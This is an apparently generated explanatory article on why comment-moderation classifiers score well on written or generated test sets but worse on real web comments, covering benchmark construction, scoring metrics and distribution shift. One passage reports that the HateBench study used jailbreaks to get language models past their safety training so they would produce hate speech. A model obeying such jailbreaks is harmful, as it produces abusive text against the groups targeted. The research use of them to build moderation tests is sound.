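# Moderation classifiers for user comments: why results on written test items do not carry over to web comments

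## Moderation classifiers, the text used to test them, and how they are scored

A moderation classifier is a program that takes a user's comment and returns a score or verdict on whether the comment breaks a rule, such as a platform's ban on hate speech, a newspaper's ban on insults or a small forum's house rules. Large sites receive far more comments than people could read, so they run classifiers on all of them and have human moderators review only a small part.

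Classifiers often do well on text that people or language models wrote as test items, but much worse on real user comments. What causes this gap, and what kind of test set would reveal it before a site relies on the classifier?

### From comment to decision

The cheaper kind of classifier is a small model that developers train on thousands of labeled comments. It gives each comment a score, usually between 0 and 1. A widely used example is Perspective, a free service that will close at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It scores comments for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic, not that the comment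 is extremely toxic.

A site must choose a threshold before it can use a classifier's scores to remove comments. The classifier flags an input x when its score s(x) is greater than the threshold τ, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a paper on medical prediction. The add-on in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* applies this rule to comment sections. It sends each comment to Perspective and rejects any that scores above the threshold, which is 0.8 by default. A lower threshold would catch more violations but also reject more harmless comments.

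Larger platforms add more steps after a classifier scores a post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Most removals are automatic, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. When a new model has low confidence, reviewers can make the final decision, which the model then learns from.

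Sending uncertain cases to people only helps if a model tends to be wrong more often when its confidence is low. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, checked this for models that accept rules and examples in ordinary language but return only a choice or a probability. On a set of English tweets, a model called Jev was right 73.5% of the time. It reported a confidence of at least 0.8 on a little over half of the tweets, and was right on 85.5% of those. A site could automate that half and have people read the rest, if it could accept roughly one error in every seven automated verdicts.

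A general language model can do the same job with no training on labelled comments. The operator writes the policy into the prompt. In OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which covers an open-weight model built for this work, the policy goes in the system message (the operator's standing instructions) and the comment goes in the user message. The model can return just 1 for a violation or 0 for none. The recommended prompt contains instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, and prompts of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) worked better in early tests. Because a 0 or 1 output has no threshold to adjust, an operator who wants different verdicts rewrites the policy, which requires no retraining.

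OpenAI reports in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat the policy-prompted model. The model is also slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its internal version assesses. Any violation that the smaller classifiers miss never reaches the larger model.

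Platforms are adopting language models anyway. Reddit's Rules Hub uses them to check posts and comments against the intent of a community's rules, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). Volunteer moderators choose whether the system sends a suspected violation to a review queue, filters it or removes it automatically, and they can test a rule on old posts before turning it on. At Meta, language models took over about half of all human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Staff quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, complain that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they should leave up. Meta says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Both figures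 are relative to human reviewers, so neither gives the share of harmless posts that the systems remove.

### Where test text comes from

To test a classifier, someone has to collect comments and decide whether each one breaks the rule. Comments that break the rule are positives, and the rest are negatives. If a site bans attacks on left-handed people, for example, a comment that attacks them is a positive.

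One option is to write functional tests, an idea from software engineering in which each test checks one ability of a program. A hateful case might read "I can't stand left-handed people", with "I can't stand left-handed scissors" as its harmless counterpart. A classifier that reacts to "can't stand" and "left-handed" will wrongly flag the second one as hateful.

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built 29 such tests for hate speech. They first listed 59 abilities worth testing, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They then dropped abilities that needed an image, another language or the surrounding conversation. They also dropped humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful text, such as threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other 11 contain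 harmless text that looks similar, including reclaimed slurs and replies that quote hate in order to denounce it. Every harmless case is a minimal change to a hateful one. HateCheck has 2,563 hateful cases and only 1,165 harmless ones, so some hateful cases have no harmless counterpart.

Most cases come from templates like "I hate [IDENTITY]", which the researchers filled with the names of seven protected groups. The drafts average about nine words. Five annotators labelled each of the 3,901 drafts, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 exceptions and everything else from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases. Annotators could also mark a case as unrealistic and almost never did, but this is a check for nonsense, and a sentence can pass it without resembling what users often post. *Multilingual HateCheck*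 (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) later added 36,582 cases in ten more languages, written by native speakers on much the same plan.

Language models can write test items far faster than people can. A model might write, for example, "Left-handed people have long inconvenienced those around them, and their refusal to adapt shows a troubling lack of respect." For *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sent six prompts about each of 34 identity groups to six language models. They ran each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get around a model's safety training. This produced 11,016 texts. They removed refusals and labelled the remaining 7,838 texts by hand to create HateBenchSet. Only 340 of its 3,641 hateful texts came from prompts without a jailbreak.

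The content of a generated set depends heavily on which models will produce hateful text when prompted. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with nine models and got no hateful text from GPT-4, GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS. Mistral-Instruct, a small open-weight model, produced the most. They also replaced the human labellers with a language model, whose labels matched human ones on 87.6% of the 900 texts checked.

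Individual generated items can look quite natural. *PersonaHate* (2026), which builds its items from personas extracted from source posts, reports that human raters judged 59% of a sample to be human-written. They rated the items 4.06 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.47 for human-written posts. But even if every item in a set could pass for human writing, the set can still contain a very different mix of comments from any actual site.

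Other items are written to fool a particular classifier. For the left-handed rule, an annotator might try "So proud of the left-handers, only took them three thousand years to work a pair of scissors", which contains no insulting word. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to do this over four rounds, and retrained the classifier after each round so that the old tricks would stop working. The resulting dataset, DynaHate, has 41,255 entries. About half of the entries in the last three rounds are slightly edited copies of other entries, intended to have the opposite label. Annotators repeatedly relied on templates and wrote unrealistic sentences to meet their targets. The researchers banned the templates, and from the third round they told annotators to take inspiration from real hateful posts and make at least one substantial change to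 each.

Researchers can also collect test comments from the web instead of writing them. Violations are rare, so they usually search for them, and a search for "idiot" might turn up "@sam ur a clumsy lefty idiot thats my seat". That comment is genuine, but the search term still affects which comments enter the test set. For one of its datasets, *Hate Lingo* (2018) kept only tweets that used an explicit hate term, mentioned another account and contained a word like "you". Annotators judged 97.8% of a sample from that dataset to be hate speech, so a classifier that flagged every tweet would appear to perform very well on it. Relying on user reports is also selective, since it includes only comments that somebody noticed and bothered to report.

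Collectors can also shape a test set less obviously, through the comments they select. PluRule, one of the benchmarks that Mazzoni and Failla use, pairs comments from the same Reddit discussion, one that breaks a named community rule and one that counts as compliant. All of the text comes from the web, but half of the comments break a rule, far more than in an ordinary thread.

Only a random draw from everything posted in a given place and period gives a representative sample. Most of the sample will be ordinary posts like "anyone know if the 14 bus is running". For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries. Public classifiers did far worse on these tweets than on functional tests. Even this sample is representative only of original tweets from those places and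 languages on that day. Finding violations this way also takes a lot of reading, since at the average rate in HateDay, annotators read more than 140 tweets for each hateful one.

The share of positives in a set is its prevalence, and it differs enormously between these sources.

| Test set | How the text got in | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues | Researchers wrote it, mostly from templates | 68.8% |
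| HateBenchSet, Shen and colleagues | Language models generated it | 46% |
| DynaHate, Vidgen and colleagues | Annotators wrote it to fool a classifier | 54% |
| Directed tweets, *Hate Lingo* | Researchers searched for hate terms | 97.8% (sample) |
| PluRule, Mazzoni and Failla | Pairs from Reddit, one violating and one compliant | 50% |
| HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues | Random draw from one day of tweets | 0.7% (average) |

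### How to score a classifier

Take an invented classifier and 10,000 comments, of which 100 break the rule. Prevalence is 1%.

| | Flagged | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless comments that it leaves alone, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 0.95. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, here 0.05. Either TPR or TNR alone can mislead. In the HateCheck results, the commercial filter SiftNinja flagged hardly anything, so it left alone every neutral sentence that named a protected group but also missed every case in the test made of sentences like "[IDENTITY] are disgusting".

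Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Here the classifier raised 575 flags and 80 were right, so precision is 0.14. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.24

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 94.9%. A classifier that flags nothing would score higher, at 99%, even though it misses all 100 violations, because it gets all 9,900 harmless comments right.

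The reason is visible once accuracy is written in terms of prevalence, π:

accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR

At 1% prevalence, the violations get one hundredth of the weight. This is also why Flores and colleagues warn against comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalence. Balanced accuracy gives the two rates equal weight whatever the prevalence:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

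The invented classifier scores 0.875. The classifier that flags nothing has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 1, so it scores 0.5. Flagging everything also scores 0.5, and flagging at random scores 0.5 on average.

Balanced accuracy does not show precision, the share of flagged comments that are violations, which moderators care about. In the table above, a balanced accuracy of 0.875 comes with about six wrong flags for every right one, because 5% of the harmless comments are flagged and they far outnumber the violations. With the same two rates on a set that is half violations, precision would be 0.94 instead of 0.14. Anyone planning automatic removal also needs to know the precision at the site's own prevalence of violations.

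All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, counting ties as half, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than random. Computing it requires the model's scores, not just its verdicts. For a model that returns only 0 or 1, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

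AUC and the threshold-based measures can move in opposite directions. Mazzoni and Failla gave a second model, Laya, five similar posts with their labels before each decision. On 14,123 social-media posts, its F1 rose from 57.3% to 59.3% because it flagged far more posts, but its AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.515, which is close to chance. On a set of Bluesky posts, with written descriptions standing in for the images, adding labelled examples in the same way raised AUC from 0.658 to 0.723, but accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 dropped from 62.2% to 50.5%. A different threshold might recover that accuracy.

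## How changes in the data change balanced accuracy

A classifier's balanced accuracy can fall from 0.91 on a test set to 0.75 on a site's own comments for several unrelated reasons. The site's abuse may be subtler than the test set's, or the classifier may give lower scores to all of the site's comments. Violations are also much rarer on a real site than in most test sets, but that difference alone cannot cause the drop. Any difference between the test data and the data a classifier is used on is a distribution shift, and the remedy depends on the kind of shift. The calculations below assume that the reference labels are correct, because labels that follow different rules from the site's would change the measured rates even if the comments stayed the same.

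### Rarer violations

In a prevalence shift, the share of violations changes but each class looks the same as before. Imagine two bins, one full of violations and one full of harmless comments. Prevalence determines how often a comment comes from the first bin, and has no effect on what is in either bin. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, call this target shift, and others call it label shift. With x for the comment and y for its label (1 for a violation, 0 for harmless), the assumption is:

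P_site(x | y) = P_test(x | y), while P_site(y) ≠ P_test(y)

It follows in a few lines that balanced accuracy cannot change. TPR is the chance that a comment from the violations bin has a score s(x) above the threshold τ:

TPR = P(s(x) > τ | y = 1) = the sum of P(x | y = 1) over all comments x with s(x) > τ

The right-hand side depends on the contents of the bin, the scores and the threshold, but not on the prevalence, π. By assumption, the contents are the same on the site as in the test set, so TPR is the same. Replacing y = 1 with y = 0 and s(x) > τ with s(x) ≤ τ gives the same result for TNR. Balanced accuracy therefore stays the same.

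The same thing is visible in the counts. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, models a change in prevalence by multiplying one column of the table of verdicts. If every harmless comment appears 99 times instead of once, the number left alone and the number wrongly flagged both grow 99-fold, and the factor cancels out of TNR. It does not cancel out of precision, which divides correct flags from one column by flags from both:

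precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR))

Take a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95.

| Prevalence | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.8% (as in HateCheck) | 0.925 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.925 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 0.925 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.7% (the HateDay average) | 0.925 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Precision and F1 would fall sharply from HateCheck to HateDay even for a classifier with the same error rates on both. If balanced accuracy also falls, something other than prevalence has changed, or the sample is too small to tell. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that estimates from heavily imbalanced test sets can have significant errors. For example, a random sample of 10,000 tweets at 0.7% prevalence contains about 70 hateful ones. If the classifier catches 63 of them, its TPR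 is 0.90, with a 95% interval from about 0.81 to 0.95.

AUC also does not depend on prevalence, because it compares a random violation with a random harmless comment. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, checked this on simulated scores for 100 positives and 100 negatives. They repeated each negative 99 times, which lowered prevalence from 50% to 1%. AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision (the mean precision over the whole range of recall) fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

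The meaning of a score does change, however. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities on a test set that is half violations. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that the comment breaks the rule. On a site with 1% prevalence, the odds behind every score are 99 times lower, so the same comment has odds of 4 to 99, a probability of about 0.04. Flores and colleagues give the general formula for this correction. The correction keeps the comments in the same order, so AUC does not change. But a site that corrects the scores and still flags at 0.5 will flag only comments that originally scored above 0.99. This in effect raises the threshold, so TPR will fall and TNR will rise.

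A large shift in prevalence can therefore do less harm than a small shift of another kind. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, showed this with generated images of cats, dogs and wild animals, for which they could calculate exactly how far each change moved the data. Making the three classes unequal in size barely affected accuracy, but adding noise that moved the data a similar distance made accuracy collapse. However, their classifiers were right on at least 97% of the original images, so accuracy must have been high in every class, and changing the class proportions could not have lowered it much. If a classifier catches 50% of violations and passes 99% of harmless comments, its plain accuracy would change a lot with prevalence.

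The weak point of this argument is the assumption that each class looks the same as before. Flores and colleagues find it reasonable for many medical uses, where a disease causes the symptoms and looks much the same however many people have it. The assumption is less reasonable for comments. A wave of abuse after a news event brings new targets and new phrases as well as more abusive comments. And when researchers search for slurs to raise the prevalence of abuse in a test set, they also raise the share of that abuse that contains slurs.

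### A different mix of comments

A subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of comments within a class. If violations come in several kinds k, with shares w_k that add up to 1, then TPR is a weighted average of the rates for each kind. TNR is the same sort of average over kinds j of harmless comment, with shares v_j:

TPR = Σ w_k × TPR_k

TNR = Σ v_j × TNR_j

Under the rule against attacking left-handed people, "I can't stand left-handed people" is explicit abuse, and a joke about how long they took to master scissors is implicit abuse. A question about the bus is a plain harmless comment, and "I can't stand left-handed scissors" is a harmless look-alike. Suppose a classifier handles each kind of comment as well on the site as in the test set, but the site has a larger share of the difficult kinds.

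| Kind of comment | Share the classifier gets right | Share of its class, test set | Share of its class, site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit abuse | 0.95 | 80% | 30% |
| Implicit abuse | 0.50 | 20% | 70% |
| Plain harmless | 0.99 | 90% | 60% |
| Look-alike | 0.70 | 10% | 40% |

The classifier is as accurate on each kind of comment on the site as it is on the test set, but its balanced accuracy is lower on the site because the mix of comments is different. On the test set, TPR is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86 and TNR is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.96, so balanced accuracy is 0.91. On the site, TPR is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.635 and TNR is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.874, so balanced accuracy is 0.75.

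When a class contains two kinds of comment, the change in its rate equals the change in one kind's share times the gap between the two kinds' rates. Explicit abuse's share fell by 50 percentage points, and its detection rate is 0.45 higher than that of implicit abuse, so TPR fell by 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. For harmless comments, the same calculation gives a change of 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.087. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) proves a general version for any number of groups. The effect depends on how much the mix changes, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the mix shifts towards harder or easier groups. If all groups have the same error rate, changing the mix has no effect.

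A test set can understate a classifier's accuracy on one class and overstate it on the other. Every harmless case in HateCheck is a look-alike, so the invented classifier would have a TNR of about 0.70 on cases like those. On a site where 98% of harmless comments are plain ones, its TNR would be 0.98. If the site's abuse is also mostly implicit and the test set's is mostly explicit, the test understates TNR and overstates TPR, and the two errors partly cancel in balanced accuracy.

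A developer who does not know the future mix can still bound balanced accuracy. In this example, TPR stays between 0.50 and 0.95 and TNR between 0.70 and 0.99 whatever the mix, so balanced accuracy stays between 0.60 and 0.97. That range is wide because it allows for a site where all abuse is implicit. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) narrows it by looking for the worst result over all subpopulations above a minimum size, such as 20% of the collected data. In the example, the worst 20% of the test set's violations are the implicit ones, with a TPR of 0.50. The worst 40% would be half implicit and half explicit, with a TPR of 0.725.

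AUC gives no protection against this kind of shift. It too is a weighted average, over pairs of kinds:

AUC = Σ Σ w_k × v_j × AUC_kj

Here AUC_kj is the chance that a violation of kind k scores above a harmless comment of kind j. In most moderation tasks, the hardest pair to separate is implicit abuse and harmless look-alikes. This pair makes up 2% of all pairs in the test set above (0.2 × 0.1) and 28% on the site (0.7 × 0.4). Some bias measures isolate a single pair. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) uses one that compares harmless comments that contain certain words with toxic comments that do not. A low value is typical of a classifier that wrongly flags the words themselves.

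The weighted averages also suggest that performance on a site could be predicted without labelling its comments, by estimating the new shares and reweighting the old results. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, worked out when this is possible. Their model, sparse joint shift, allows the labels and a few features to change together, as long as the distribution of the other features stays the same given those labels and features. In their motivating example, customer cancellations rise in some states and fall in others, but the customers who cancel in any one state look as they did before. For comments, the kind of abuse could replace the state. On several real datasets, their method reduced the error of the performance estimate by up to 66% compared with standard methods.

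An assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen, Zaharia and Zou note that if the labels can change arbitrarily, two sources with identical features can have completely different error rates, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the difference. The assumption also fails if a kind of comment becomes harder to classify. Implicit abuse on one forum may rely on jokes that the test writers never heard, in which case the 0.50 in the table no longer applies to that forum.

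### Scores that move and scores that overlap

When a kind of comment does become harder, the cause is in the scores, and it matters a great deal which way they have changed. Suppose that harmless comments have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and violations have normally distributed scores with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. (Many classifiers compute an unlimited score like this and squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 at the end, which does not affect the order.) The best threshold for balanced accuracy is midway, at 1. Each mean is then one standard deviation from the threshold, so TPR and TNR are both Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. In general, for two means a distance d apart:

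best balanced accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

With d = 2, balanced accuracy is 0.84 and AUC is 0.92.

Suppose that on a new site both classes score one point lower, perhaps because the comments are shorter and contain less text that could raise the score. The mean is now −1 for harmless comments and 1 for violations, and the threshold is still 1. TPR falls to 0.50, TNR rises to 0.98 and balanced accuracy drops to 0.74. AUC is still 0.92, because the shift doesn't change how violations rank against harmless comments. Lowering the threshold to 0 brings balanced accuracy back to 0.84 without retraining.

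Suppose instead that harmless comments keep their mean of 0 and the mean for violations drops to 1. Balanced accuracy at the old threshold is 0.67, much as in the previous case, but AUC has dropped to 0.76, and even the best threshold, 0.5, gives a balanced accuracy of only 0.69. Adjusting the threshold therefore recovers 0.02 of the 0.17 that was lost, and recovering the rest requires a classifier that better separates violations from harmless comments.

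| Mean scores, harmless and violating | AUC | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Real classifiers show both problems. Becker and colleagues found that the best threshold differed widely between hate-speech detectors, and that some performed much worse outside a narrow range of thresholds. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that the best threshold for one classifier of malicious chatbot prompts (not comments) ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets not used in its training. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 on the combined data raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. The threshold that maximises F1 depends on prevalence, so differences in prevalence, rather than shifts in the scores, may explain part of that spread. But neither prevalence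 nor a badly placed threshold can explain why AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 across the datasets.

Scores probably rarely all move together. If only half of each class scores one point lower, a single threshold can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.81. Using a separate threshold for each half would restore it to 0.84. AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.90 because some violations from the lowered half now rank below harmless comments from the other half. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) gives an example in which all comments about a certain group get much higher scores than the rest. AUC is 1.0 within the group, but 0.76 when harmless comments about the group are compared with toxic comments about anything else. Smaller shifts may not change the ranking, in which case AUC stays the same even if comments cross the threshold.

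Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, show how a site can measure the two problems separately. They assign a loss to each wrong decision and split the avoidable loss into two parts. The first part arises because scores do not match actual probabilities. Recalibration, which maps each score to the observed share of violations at that score, removes all of it. So does a new threshold, as long as the share of violations never falls as the score rises. The second part arises because comments with the same score can have different chances of being violations, and no method that uses only the score can tell those comments apart.

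They tested this on six pretrained hate-speech models and 14 datasets. Their estimate of the first part closely predicted how much the models gained from isotonic regression, a simple form of recalibration (r² = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect fit). The two parts together predicted the gain from retraining the last layer of the model (r² = 0.83), while AUC and the usual calibration measures predicted it poorly (r² of 0.2 at most). More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than isotonic regression. Retraining gained more but took far more computing time. Stacking a second model on the first took the most, about ten million times as much as isotonic regression. A site with a few labelled comments of its own would therefore do well to try a new threshold first and retrain only if much of the loss remains.

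### What balanced accuracy hides

Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, so it can stay the same when both change. In the earlier example, where harmless comments have a mean score of 0 and violations a mean of 2, a site that wants few wrongful flags might use a threshold of 1.5, which gives a TPR of 0.69 and a TNR of 0.93. If all scores then rise by one point, TPR becomes 0.93 and TNR becomes 0.69, but balanced accuracy stays at 0.81 and AUC at 0.92. Among 10,000 comments with 100 violations, the classifier now catches 93 violations instead of 69 and wrongly flags about 3,050 harmless comments instead of about 660.

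Equal gains in balanced accuracy can have very different effects on precision. For a classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95, precision at 1% prevalence is 0.15. Raising TNR to 0.991 adds about 0.02 to balanced accuracy and increases precision to 0.50, while raising TPR to 0.941 adds the same amount but increases precision only to 0.16.

Balanced accuracy gives more weight to errors on the rarer class. One missed violation lowers TPR by one over the number of violations, and one wrongful flag lowers TNR by one over the number of harmless comments. At 1% prevalence, a missed violation therefore counts as much as 99 wrongful flags, and a site that sets its threshold to maximise balanced accuracy will flag any comment with more than a 1% chance of breaking the rule. That might suit a search for credible threats, but it is a bad policy for deleting rude comments automatically.

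In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two classifiers of chatbot responses on 1,000 examples, 83 of them violations. Judge A catches 63 violations with 133 wrongful flags, and judge B catches 47 with 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), while B has the higher precision (0.41 against 0.32), F1 and accuracy. Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge, but its 16 extra catches come with 64 extra wrongful flags, four for each catch. A moderation team can easily accept that ratio if people review every flag, but it is much harder to justify if the system deletes comments on its own.

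Their preference makes sense because they want to estimate how common violations are. If the true prevalence is π, the classifier flags this share of all comments:

flagged share = TPR × π + (1 − TNR) × (1 − π)

When the share of comments that violate the rules (π) changes, the flagged share changes by TPR + TNR − 1 times as much. This factor, Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. With a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95, it is 0.85, so if violations double from 1% to 2% of comments, the flagged share rises from 5.85% to 6.70%. A rise in abuse is easier to detect with a classifier that has a higher balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking chatbots by violation rate 75% of the time, against 62% for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so many of the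 judges were far less accurate than any a company would consider using.

Balanced accuracy has two other advantages over F1 for comparing test sets. Because prevalence does not affect it, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends the balanced error rate (1 minus balanced accuracy) or AUC when the prevalence in deployment is unknown, and gives documents collected from the internet as an example. Balanced accuracy also gives useless classifiers 0.5 on every test set, whereas a classifier that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on a set that is half violations and 0.82 at HateCheck's prevalence.

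Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, only partly solves this. On one dataset in *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a small model that labelled almost every comment as hate had a macro-F1 of 0.220, while labelling none of them as hate would have scored 0.431. Neither approach separates hateful comments from harmless ones. The second scores higher only because about three quarters of the comments were harmless (an estimate based on the 0.431 score).

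Precision alone can also make a classifier look better than it is. Mazzoni and Failla report that on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, the model Laya had a precision of 72.3% and a recall of 6.1%. Even if it had never flagged a harmless comment, its balanced accuracy would have been only 0.53.

One advantage of F1 over balanced accuracy is that it ignores harmless comments that the classifier leaves alone. Baygin and colleagues took a classifier with 90 correct flags, 10 misses and 10 wrongful flags, and increased the number of harmless comments it correctly left alone from 100 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.90, while balanced accuracy would rise from 0.90 to 0.95. Adding easy harmless comments to a test set, such as questions about buses, can therefore raise balanced accuracy by changing the mix of harmless comments, without the classifier improving.

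F1 also reflects moderators' workload, as long as the test set has the same prevalence as the site. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) makes the same point about medicine, saying that measures like F1 are unreliable when prevalence changes but can match what clinicians care about much better. Comparing classifiers by F1 at one fixed threshold is still risky. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), a new method for predicting diabetes appeared to beat the baseline by 0.089 in F1 on a population where the disease was more common. The advantage disappeared when the baseline's threshold was also tuned, using only the original data.

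Average precision avoids the choice of threshold, and many researchers recommend it over AUC for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that rarity is not a good reason to prefer it. Correcting the order of two neighbouring comments raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises average precision more near the top. Average precision therefore suits a site whose moderators can read only the few hundred highest-scoring comments, but not one whose moderators worry about missing violations with low scores.

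Selecting models by average precision can also be unfair to groups with few positive cases. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, it favoured the first group. In the more realistic simulation, ranking within the second group got worse. On a platform with many communities, selecting a classifier this way could improve moderation where abuse is common and worsen it where abuse is rare.

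*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, reports the true-positive rate, false-positive rate and F1 as well as AUC, both overall and for each targeted group. Reporting the two rates separately is the most useful of these choices, because a site that knows both rates and roughly knows its own prevalence can calculate the precision its moderators will see, as long as each class looks the same as it did in the test.

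## What a classifier learns from written and generated examples

People and language models asked to write example comments tend to produce obvious violations, repeat the same phrases, and write harmful and harmless comments in different styles. A classifier trained on these examples can learn to separate the two using features that have little to do with the moderation rule. In comments from a real site, those features are either missing or unrelated to whether a comment is harmful.

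### Cues that work only inside the dataset

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores separate the violations in the training data from the harmless items. Any feature that helps will do, including a word, the length or the punctuation. Take a very crude classifier for the rule against attacking left-handed people, which flags every comment that contains the phrase "left-handed people" and nothing else. Its TPR is the share of violations that contain the phrase, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless comments that contain it. Therefore:

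balanced accuracy = 1/2 + (P(cue | violation) − P(cue | harmless)) / 2

With invented figures:

| Comments | Violations with the phrase | Harmless comments with the phrase | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written items | 90% | 30% | 0.80 |
| General forum, where most people write "lefties" | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Forum for left-handed people | 60% | 60% | 0.50 |

Testing on held-out written items does not reveal the problem. The same writers produced them, so the phrase is just as common there and the classifier still scores 0.80. Real classifiers combine thousands of cues, but once a few easy ones sort most of the training items correctly, few errors remain to teach the classifier subtler cues.

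*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that OpenAI built for the text users send to its language models, which is mostly prompts, not comments. The classifier sometimes flagged the phrase "all immigrants." on its own as hate. That phrase, including the full stop, occurred in 21 training examples taken from HateCheck, 17 of them hateful. The paper warns that a classifier can overgeneralise in the same way to anything of the form "X is hateful". OpenAI's classifier also gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples came from datasets of tweets. HateCheck includes harmless examples that resemble hateful ones, which should discourage this kind of overgeneralisation, but there are too few of them to balance every phrase.

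To find such phrases, Markov and colleagues deleted pieces of each training example until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. On average, this cut an example from 722 characters to 16. They estimate that about 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe, so the classifier was usually reacting to the right words. The other 3% included stray punctuation and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised. But only explicit violations can be recognised from 16 characters, and a joke about how long left-handers took to master scissors contains no such fragment.

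To keep the classifier from relying on this shortcut, OpenAI's researchers added more written examples. They filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with names of groups to make hateful examples, and with objects such as "black blanket" to make harmless ones, so that neither the insult nor the group name alone predicted the label. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised average precision for hateful content on OpenAI's real traffic from 0.417 to 0.551.

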